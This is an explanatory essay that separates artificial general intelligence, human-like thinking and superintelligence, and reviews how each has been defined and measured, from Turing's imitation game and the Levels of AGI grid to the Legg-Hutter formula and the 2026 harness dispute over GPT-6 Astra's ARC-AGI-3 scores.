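# AGI, Human-like Cognition and Superintelligence: The Distinctions and Their Use in Policy and Forecasting

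## What the three terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), human-like thinking and superintelligence are three different properties a machine might have, though writing about artificial intelligence (AI) often treats them as one. Chess programs, for example, are superhuman at their task but neither general nor human-like. The online essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* recalls that in November 2020 the program Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top grandmasters, while playing two pawns down. Komodo can do nothing outside chess. The essay also sets out a position in which White has extra pieces but cannot use them as long as Black declines to capture and keeps moving the king. A human player soon sees that this is a draw. Stockfish, another of the strongest programs, relies on searching deep into possible sequences of moves,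 and it evaluated White as clearly ahead until someone played the moves out.

AGI means a system competent across most cognitive tasks. Many definitions also set a standard of performance. *AGI*, a memo by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives the common definition as a hypothetical system at least as capable as humans "across the vast majority of cognitive tasks". Superintelligence means a system far better than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, so a system that beats everyone only at chess does not qualify. "Human-like" means resembling people, and a human-like system may perform well or badly.

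### Three questions to ask of any system

The breadth of a system's abilities is a matter of degree. Ben Goertzel, who did more than anyone to spread the term "AGI", concedes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that every real system has limits and handles some kinds of problem better than others. He has also proposed a formal measure of how general an intelligence is, separate from how intelligent it is.

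*Superintelligent*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, sets out a scale for performance within a single domain. A subhuman system does worse than most people, and a par-human one does about as well as most. A weakly superhuman system beats all humans most of the time, and a strongly superhuman one beats them all by a wide margin. The top grade is optimal play, which cannot be improved on. It is included because in some games, such as noughts and crosses, a careful human can force a draw against any opponent, however intelligent.

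Such a scale also needs people to compare with, and people differ. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that culture, education and access to tools vary so much that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, and calls the phrase a "sociological comparison". This objection applies to the phrase used on its own, but much less to a statement such as "better than nine in ten practising lawyers on this examination", which names both the people and the task.

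*How closely does the system resemble a person?* A system can resemble people in its behaviour, for instance in conversation. It can also have a similar pattern of strengths and weaknesses, doing badly at the tasks people find hard, or reach its answers by internal steps comparable to those of human thought. Any of these similarities can occur without the others.

How well a system performs does not show how broad its abilities are, or vice versa. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which were general though "barely articulate". The table applies the three questions to five cases, two of which do not exist: the superintelligence and the simulated human brain (a computer model that copies one person's brain neuron by neuron).

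| System | Breadth | Performance | Resemblance to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Arithmetic | Far above any person | None to speak of |
| Chess engine | One game | Above the best grandmasters | Slight; it misjudges some positions that people find easy |
| Current frontier language model | Very wide: most tasks that fit into words or into work on a computer | Uneven: expert or better at some tasks, below ordinary people at others | Close in conversation, less so in its strengths and weaknesses; inner process in dispute |
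| Simulated human brain | That of the person copied | That of the person copied, perhaps at higher speed | Close in every sense |
| Superintelligence | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Far above the best humans | Open |

"Superintelligence" specifies breadth and performance but not resemblance to humans. "AGI" specifies breadth, often with human level as the minimum performance, and "human-like" specifies only resemblance. A sufficiently accurate simulation of a person's whole brain would also have that person's range and level of ability, but copying a single feature of human thought would not guarantee either.

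### Where the terms came from

The mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to be worth discussing, so in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) he proposed a game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of picking correctly after five minutes.

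The game tests only behaviour, regardless of how the machine produces it, and it rewards human failings. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and replies 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. A machine that answered such sums instantly and correctly would be identified as a machine, just as a man pretending to be a machine would, in Turing's words, make "a very poor showing". Turing himself raised the objection that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does manage to play the game well. Success would thus count in a machine's favour, but failure would show little, because a capable machine that thinks very differently from people would fail too.

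I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

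Good's definition covers only breadth and performance, but he also had expectations about how the machine would be built. He held that designers would need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both. He expected a large artificial neural network that would learn by reward and punishment and be taught much like a child, and he thought people would probably build the first machine in their "own image". He estimated that, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, simulating the neurons of "a whole man" might cost a hundred billion dollars. He declined to guess at the principles of later machines designed by ultraintelligent ones.

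The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud applied it to systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence. This definition describes what a system can do and leaves open how it thinks. Gubrud added that such systems might be modeled on the brain but did not have to be, and that they need not be conscious. He expected real ones to be "only roughly anthropomorphic".

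The term entered the field through a book that Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing around 2002, on AI with broad abilities "at the human level and beyond". Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The editors saw drawbacks in the existing name, "strong AI". It implied that other systems were weak, which was an odd description of the chess computer Deep Blue, and philosophers already used it in a debate over whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" also appealed because it recalled the *g* factor, the general mental ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

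The meaning of AGI has since changed. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the neural-network researcher Christopher Kanan writes that AGI in the 2000s meant a machine with human-like generality that could learn new tasks and carry knowledge from one domain to another. In the 2020s, he writes, it means an autonomous system that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. This newer meaning is close to the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which METR quotes: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Kanan regards the older and newer meanings as separate targets and predicts that the single label will fall out of use. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people now also say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or when they are asking whether a machine is conscious. So when OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had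 arrived or was imminent, listeners could interpret the claim in several ways.

The most widely used definition of "superintelligence" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) applies the term to an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ..." (p. 22, according to the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*). This is a little looser than the definition in an earlier text by Bostrom, which required a general intelligence far ahead of the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain", rather than "virtually all". Both definitions require superiority across many domains. Wilks (2019), a critic of Bostrom's warnings, pointed out that a definition without this requirement would be useless, because computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains, "from arithmetic to chess".

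### How "human-level" and "human-like" ran together

In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) distinguish human-like intelligence, which means thinking by processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which means thinking as well as humans do. A machine may reach human level through very different processes, or use human-like processes and still fall well below that level. They observe that people nonetheless use the two terms interchangeably.

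History partly explains the habit. People were long the only known example of an intelligence that could tackle almost any problem, so "general" and "like us" described the same creatures. Turing then used likeness as evidence of ability in his game. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which many regard as the start of AI as a research field, included both aims. It conjectured, as Bostrom quotes it, that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described so precisely "that a machine can be made to simulate it", and it also promised work on "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". Simulating intelligence means aiming for resemblance, whereas solving those problems requires only performance. Nobody in 1956 had much reason to separate the two aims, and Good continued to link them by expecting the design of the first ultraintelligent machine to borrow from the brain.

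"Human-like" can refer to behaviour or to inner process. Subasioglu and Subasioglu class Turing's game with performance-based definitions because it does not examine what goes on inside the machine. But a machine passes only by behaving like a person, so the game tests human likeness in the behavioural sense only. A writer who calls a system human-like therefore has to specify which sense they mean.

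### Language models, benchmarks and agents

Most current argument about AGI concerns language models, which are programs trained to predict the next word in a passage of text. Developers show the model an enormous amount of writing and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Predicting well requires knowing grammar and, as Musser explains, a good deal about the world. Further training teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions. "Frontier" models are the most capable at a given time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Recent gains have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from letting a model use more computing power to write out intermediate steps before its final answer.

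A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as programming problems or exam questions, with a rule for scoring them. Researchers use it to compare systems with one another or with people who have attempted the same tasks. High scores can be misleading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in the world. Subasioglu and Subasioglu note that test questions turn up in the text used for training, so a score reflects both ability and prior exposure. Good had the same worry about chess in the 1960s. He wrote that a program that beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap would have won "a hollow victory", and he suggested shuffling the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings would not help.

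An AI agent is a system that acts with limited human oversight. A user gives it a goal, and it takes a step, such as running a program or opening a web page, then uses the result to choose the next one. Many agents are language models connected to software tools. One example is Claude Code, which writes and edits computer programs. Agents are relevant to defining AGI because several definitions require sustained work as well as good answers. For its own purposes, METR uses "AGI" only for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, even on complex projects that last for months.

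Language models' abilities are also uneven, which many writers call "jagged". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, found that leading systems passed professional licensing examinations in law and medicine and answered PhD-level science questions as well as specialists, yet struggled to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic mistakes in long pieces of work. The weak spots change with each generation of models, but as long as abilities remain this uneven, "human-level" is hard to apply to a whole system, because a person who could pass the examinations could also count the objects.

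### The questions that follow

Distinguishing the three terms lets us separate several questions that are often treated as one. What would show that a system has general intelligence, and does any system have it already? Must a general intelligence think like a human? What can we learn about the connection between method and ability from chess and Go programs, and from other problem solvers that use nonhuman methods? Does superintelligence have to come after AGI, or could it arrive by another route? There are also practical questions, since a forecast date for "AGI" may refer to any of several events, and a law or proposed ban has to specify which systems it covers. For people who expect general AI to be a long way off, the question is whether these distinctions are useful to policy in the meantime.

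## General intelligence and the ways of measuring it

Measuring general intelligence requires deciding which tasks count and how well a system must do them. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out that one must also decide whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. Four well-known measures make these choices differently, and they vary widely in how much they use humans as a reference. Researchers at Google DeepMind grade a system by the share of skilled adults it outperforms. Another group scores systems on ten abilities that psychologists test in humans. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wrote a formula that makes no reference to humans. François Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns new skills, and in practice he judges that efficiency by comparison with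 humans.

### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI*, first published in 2023 by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, places systems on a grid of breadth and performance. A narrow system handles a clearly limited task or set of tasks, and a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance has five levels above "No AI". The paper's examples date from 2023.

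| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and similar chatbots |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None yet |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers, image generators | None yet |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None yet |
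| Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet (the grid's name for this cell is artificial superintelligence) |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is measured against that of fluent, literate adults. To be rated at a given level, a general system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks. A model could therefore prove theorems better than 99 in 100 mathematicians and still rank as Emerging if it fell short of the median skilled adult on most other tasks.

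This scheme scores systems against people on tasks that people do. Morris and colleagues chose to judge only what a system can do, so it need not work the way a person does. The main difficulty is practical, because *Levels of AGI* does not settle which tasks make up the "wide range", and a percentile on any task requires a sample of skilled people who have attempted it. Without an agreed set of tasks and those samples, calling a system a Competent AGI is an estimate.

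### Ten abilities from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does specify the tasks. It defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities, and it scores this using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human abilities behind most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory over about a century by giving batteries of tests to large numbers of people and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. Each such group suggests an underlying ability.

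The framework tests ten broad abilities, most of which divide into narrower ones with their own tasks. Many of the tasks are easy for people, such as saying what happens when someone drops a glass bottle on concrete, or remembering the gist of a story. Hendrycks and colleagues test the abilities separately because a system can sometimes complete a broad task by working around a missing ability. Each broad ability counts for ten points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

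| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving what is stored | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
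| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models. The 57 per cent is therefore the score of a system that newer ones have long since overtaken, and it does not show how far current models are from 100 per cent.

A total score also hides how much a system's performance varies across abilities. Suppose one system scores 60 per cent on all ten abilities, while another scores 100 per cent on six and zero on the other four. Both average 60 per cent. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 60 per cent for the even system and zero for the uneven one, because a single zero makes the product zero. Unlike the ordinary average, which measures total coverage, the geometric mean penalises gaps, so it is closer to what most people mean by "general".

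The geometric mean penalises low scores too heavily to be the only figure reported, and the full table of scores is more informative than either it or the ordinary average. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero because neither scored anything for storing new memories, which would hide all the progress between them. The result also depends heavily on where psychologists draw the line between abilities. If storage and retrieval counted as a single ability, memory, GPT-5 would score 20 per cent on it, and its geometric mean over the resulting nine abilities would rise from zero to about 54 per cent. Its ordinary average would rise only from 57 to 61 per cent.

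This measure is modelled on people more closely than any of the others. Its list of abilities comes from how humans differ from one another, and machines' abilities need not divide along the same lines. Hendrycks and colleagues justify the choice by pointing out that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. They also limit what a high score would mean by setting the standard at one well-educated adult, rather than the combined knowledge of all such adults, and by leaving out physical skills and economically valuable specialist knowledge. A system could therefore score 100 without meeting OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires the ability to do most paid work.

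### The Legg-Hutter score

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", set out with Marcus Hutter in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) to define intelligence for any agent whatever. Their informal definition, as Goldfeder and colleagues quote it, is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

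Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its score. An environment, μ, is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze or a card game. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it on a chosen reference computer. Σ_μ means adding up the results over every environment that a computer program could generate.

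The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of each environment, and every extra bit of complexity halves it. Some weighting is necessary because the sum covers infinitely many environments and would otherwise have no finite value. Legg and Hutter chose to favour simple environments in the spirit of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

For example, suppose there are three environments with complexities of 2, 4 and 6 bits, and therefore weights of 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64. An agent that earns the maximum reward in the simplest environment and none in the others scores 0.25. An agent that does the reverse scores 1/16 + 1/64, or about 0.08, which is less than a third as much even though it masters twice as many environments.

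The formula includes no human task, tester or pass mark, so it could in principle rate a chess engine, an octopus and a person on the same scale, without giving the person a special place on it. One obstacle to using it as a test is that no procedure can find K(μ) in every case. A program shorter than the best one known may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever produce the right output. The exact score therefore cannot be computed, but Legg and Joel Veness built an approximation in 2011 by sampling random programs as environments.

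The other obstacle is the choice of reference computer. Someone could choose one on which the 6-bit environment takes 2 bits to describe and the 2-bit environment takes 6. In the example above, the agent that masters only the 2-bit environment would then drop from 0.25 to about 0.02, while the other agent would rise from 0.08 to about 0.31, reversing the ranking. Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed in 2015 that, with a suitable reference computer, any agent that a computer can run comes close to the maximum score. The formula leaves people out of the definition of intelligence, but its scores still depend on a person's choice of reference computer, and it gives no rule for making that choice.

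### Learning something new

Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill because a developer can make a system, such as a chess engine, excel at one task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or practice material, even if it cannot do other tasks. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what the system started with (its priors), what it has practised on (its experience), and how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. Under this definition, if two systems reach the same skill, the one that needed less prior knowledge and less practice is more intelligent.

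The ARC-AGI benchmarks apply this idea. In the first version, a few worked examples on coloured grids demonstrate a rule, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reported that a public contest had raised the best score on its private puzzles from 33 to 55.5 per cent in a year, against a target of 85. Models have since passed that target. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November 2026, at 98.5 per cent on the first version and 95.8 per cent on its successor, ARC-AGI-2.

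ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. At each step, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The player is not told what the objects are, what the rules are or what the goal is. It has to explore by acting, form a hypothesis about how the game works, and carry what it has learned from one level to the next. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the designers also exclude the cultural knowledge that a language model would usually rely on.

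The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time. A score of 100 per cent means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. Ordinary players score lower than this, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. The best verified score for a frontier model was 0.51 per cent in March. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 7.78 per cent in early July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent later that month, according to ARC Prize.

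The test therefore relies on people throughout, though it draws less of its subject matter from them than the psychometric score does. The designers allow only the basic background knowledge that they think all humans share, adjust the difficulty using human testers, and measure efficiency against that of human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The score measures efficiency in moves and excludes the cost of computing, which is why ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots cost beside performance.

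### GPT-6 Astra and the claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. His other remarks were more guarded. According to *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026), he said it was not unreasonable to believe that the AGI era had begun and suggested that people might one day look back on Astra as its start. OpenAI did not formally declare that it had built AGI. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that month that AGI had arrived, and one side of a dispute in *Nature* had already made a similar case for earlier language models.

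OpenAI's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary software. Astra took roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld task, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took about 75 and scored 65.7 per cent. Franzen also reports a score of 74.1 per cent on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. These are excellent results in several kinds of work, but they cannot show that Astra outperforms humans at most of it, because the tests were not chosen as a sample of paid jobs and include no comparison with the people who do those jobs.

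Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 attracted the most attention. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, which differ because they were obtained with different harnesses. A harness is the software that sends the model the state of the game, passes its moves back, and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still see. ARC Prize's standard harness treats every developer's model alike and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and condenses the record when it becomes too long so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

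OpenAI had argued for this second arrangement in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time with only brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced only a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that these settings match the way its products run. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without any one provider's settings keeps the comparison between models fair.

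Each side is right about a different use of the score. A test of what a deployed system can do should include its memory, just as a test of a human player would let them remember the plan behind their last move. A ranking of models from rival companies has to use the same surrounding software, or harness, for all of them. Mixing the two uses leads to misleading comparisons. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent spread through the press, although the two figures came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra, still an eightfold increase.

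Constantin's title goes too far, though one figure in the article lends it some support. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort on the standard harness. Memory mattered more than extra thinking. But Sol had retained its reasoning and summaries too when it scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, so the high score required both a better model and better memory. The adapter also lowered the cost. On the standard harness, reducing Astra's effort from maximum to medium cut its score to 38.6 per cent and raised the cost from about $26,000 to $48,000, because the model needed more moves to solve each game. With the adapter, Astra scored above 98 per cent at both settings and cost less than $20,000.

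Chollet's definition can help decide which kinds of help should count against a system. Zeng and colleagues got GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had scored 13.3 per cent, to score 95.35 per cent on the public games by using a harness. The harness makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and plan inside it. People supplied this strategy for exploring unknown games, so in Chollet's terms it adds to the system's priors. The Provider Adapter supplies memory but no advice on how to play. Astra seems to have found much the same strategy without such prompting. ARC Prize observed it representing the games' mechanics as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track them. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

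That is good evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar things quickly within the narrow setting of these games, but ARC Prize, as Constantin reports, said it was not claiming AGI. This caution fits the purpose of the series, which is to track the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI by finding things that people still learn more easily than machines do. When models close the gap on one version, the designers look for another gap. Faisal (2026) writes in *ARC Prize 2026* that the designers plan to release ARC-AGI-4 early in 2027 and to aim it at the invention of new ideas. A high score is also weaker evidence of generality when the system was made for the test. Faisal mentions a model trained from scratch that scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2 with only 76 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model.

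By the end of 2026 Astra's score was no longer exceptional. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. ARC Prize does not name the harness, but these scores appear to come from the adapter, since those for GPT-6.2 and another Gemini model match the adapter results that Faisal gives. On the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2 per cent, GPT-6.2 Astra has 70.3, and Gemini 4 Argon falls from 97.5 to 49.8. Readers therefore cannot tell which company's model is ahead from an ARC-AGI-3 score unless they know the set-up.

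The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models and a co-author of the psychometric definition, accepted that Astra was a real advance, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) he denied that success on ARC-AGI proves AGI. Marcus, who had earlier agreed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage on a list of tasks for a bet about AI progress, expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer and to run into many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. His point about checking is fair, because games, mathematics and much of programming give a clear signal of success, which makes them easier to train on and to test. A great deal of paid work gives no such signal. ARC-AGI-3 cannot show whether Astra's speed of learning carries over to that work, because all the benchmark's tasks are games.

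### Are people general?

All these measures except the Legg-Hutter score treat people as the model of a general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, deny that people are general. They argue that evolution equipped humans for the tasks on which survival depended, and that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. People find chess harder than walking across a room, but machines struggle with walking, and an ordinary computer can play chess better than anyone alive. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player in history, who is good at chess only by comparison with other humans. If even the best human player does so badly at a task that is not especially difficult for a computer, they conclude, human adaptability must be confined to a narrow range.

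They then test the usual definitions of AGI against three requirements: the goal must be achievable, the definition must be consistent, and someone must be able to assess progress. Definitions that refer to human abilities fail on consistency because they count humans, who are specialised, as general. The Legg-Hutter definition fails on achievability. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no single learning method works best on every problem, and argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. OpenAI's definition fails on assessment because it would require tests for an ever-growing list of jobs.

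They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which can learn to outperform humans at anything important that people do and can also do tasks that people cannot. They would measure progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. They expect such systems to specialise, as organisms and companies do under competition, because a system that concentrates on a few tasks can usually do them better than one that must also handle many unrelated ones.

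Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already answered the claim about people. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, their reply was that the claim confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. A brain, on this view, is general in the same way as a computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that nobody has enough of these. They argue that people can handle only a minute fraction of all possible problems within a real lifetime, and that what people could do with unlimited resources has no bearing on what they are. Their argument is the stronger one on this point, because an appeal to infinite time would also make a very slow and simple computer general.

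A better and more modest reply is that breadth is a matter of degree, as Goertzel concedes. Calling people general means that they are much broader than any chess engine, not that they can do everything. Carlsen's losses to computers concern performance in one domain, whereas the word "general" was meant to capture the fact that the same kind of brain can learn chess, law, plumbing and Portuguese. Hendrycks and colleagues ask a machine only for the versatility of an educated adult, and whether a machine meets that standard does not depend on whether adults are general in some absolute sense.

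The appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem is also weaker than it looks. The theorem averages performance over all possible problems with equal weight, and the overwhelming majority of those have no pattern to learn. The Legg-Hutter score instead gives more weight to simple environments, which do have patterns, so some methods perform better than others. The obstacles to using the score are that nobody can compute it and that it depends on the choice of reference computer.

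The objection is still right that anyone who uses "general" should state the range of tasks, and that a range drawn entirely from human life will omit useful things no human can do, such as predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. SAI includes such tasks. It also sets a higher standard than most definitions of AGI, since a machine that only equalled human experts at everything would not qualify. But it has the same assessment problem that Goldfeder and colleagues find in OpenAI's definition, because somebody has to decide which tasks are important and then test a system on them. ARC-AGI-3 already measures how quickly a system adapts, but only to games with no practical importance. A test of SAI would have to measure this on important work, such as running a clinic or repairing a power grid, where each trial is slow and expensive and people disagree about what counts as success.

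## Must a general intelligence think like a human?

Most definitions of AGI do not require a system to think like a human, because they specify what it can do and not how it does it. Some philosophers reply that such definitions leave out something essential to intelligence. Some scientists have a practical objection. They suspect that a process very unlike human thought will fail on problems nobody has prepared it for. The evidence so far counts against requiring a human process, but it also gives a good reason to study how a system works, since knowing this helps predict what the system will do on untested tasks.

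### Outward and inward likeness

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it thinks like us, so a dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts like us on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so through the same underlying mechanisms. Turing's game tests only for outward familiarity, and only in conversation. Familiarity depends on who "we" are, so a typical member of a rich industrial society will find a hunter-gatherer's way of thinking less familiar than a neighbour's.

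A system can act like a person in one task without having a person's overall pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Researchers at the University of California San Diego ran a Turing test in which judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Erika Johnson, who reported on the result for the university in 2026, wrote that judges chose the actual humans much less often. But the strengths and weaknesses of such chatbots were quite unlike a person's.

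The philosopher Susan Schneider's term "strict AGI", as Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain it, means AI whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. Its internal workings can be of any kind, but it must not perform conspicuously better or worse than people. Schneider remarks that even if developers fixed all the weaknesses of today's chatbots, they would have to "dumb down" the chatbots in some respects to meet this standard. Her term "savant system" refers to a system that falls below the standard in some abilities and exceeds it in at least one. The name comes from savant syndrome, a label that many autistic people consider deeply problematic, and "uneven ability profile" describes the same pattern without it.

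Strict AGI therefore depends more on how closely a machine resembles a human than on how much it can do. Suppose a machine could do everything an educated adult can do and could also multiply twenty-digit numbers instantly. It would fail the test for strict AGI because of the multiplication, even though the extra skill would not make it less general.

### The argument from goals

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case that a general intelligence need not resemble us has two premises and a conclusion:

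1. Intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments.
2. Different processes can give a system that capacity.
3. So a general intelligence need not work as a human mind does.

The same reasoning applies to the ability profile, because two systems can each cover a wide range of abilities without covering the same one. People cannot sense electric fields in water, for example, but most writers still count them as general. Behaviour is a little different, because if a system's range of goals includes human tasks, it will often succeed by giving the same answers as a successful person. This resemblance comes from both being right, and it does not extend to their mistakes or their manner.

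The first premise resembles Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject any single score. They argue that there is no one correct way to weight goals and environments, so a system might score far above a person on one reasonable formula and far below on another. This is a problem for anyone who wants to set a threshold, but it doesn't weaken the argument about likeness.

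A more serious objection is that the premise leaves out part of what people mean by intelligence. In the discussion under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy website Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin wrote that we first understand intelligence through what we ourselves do, and attribute it to others when we have good reason to think they are doing something "appropriately similar". On this view, producing the same outputs is not enough. If this is right, "intelligence" means, in part, having a process similar to ours, and the argument fails at its first step.

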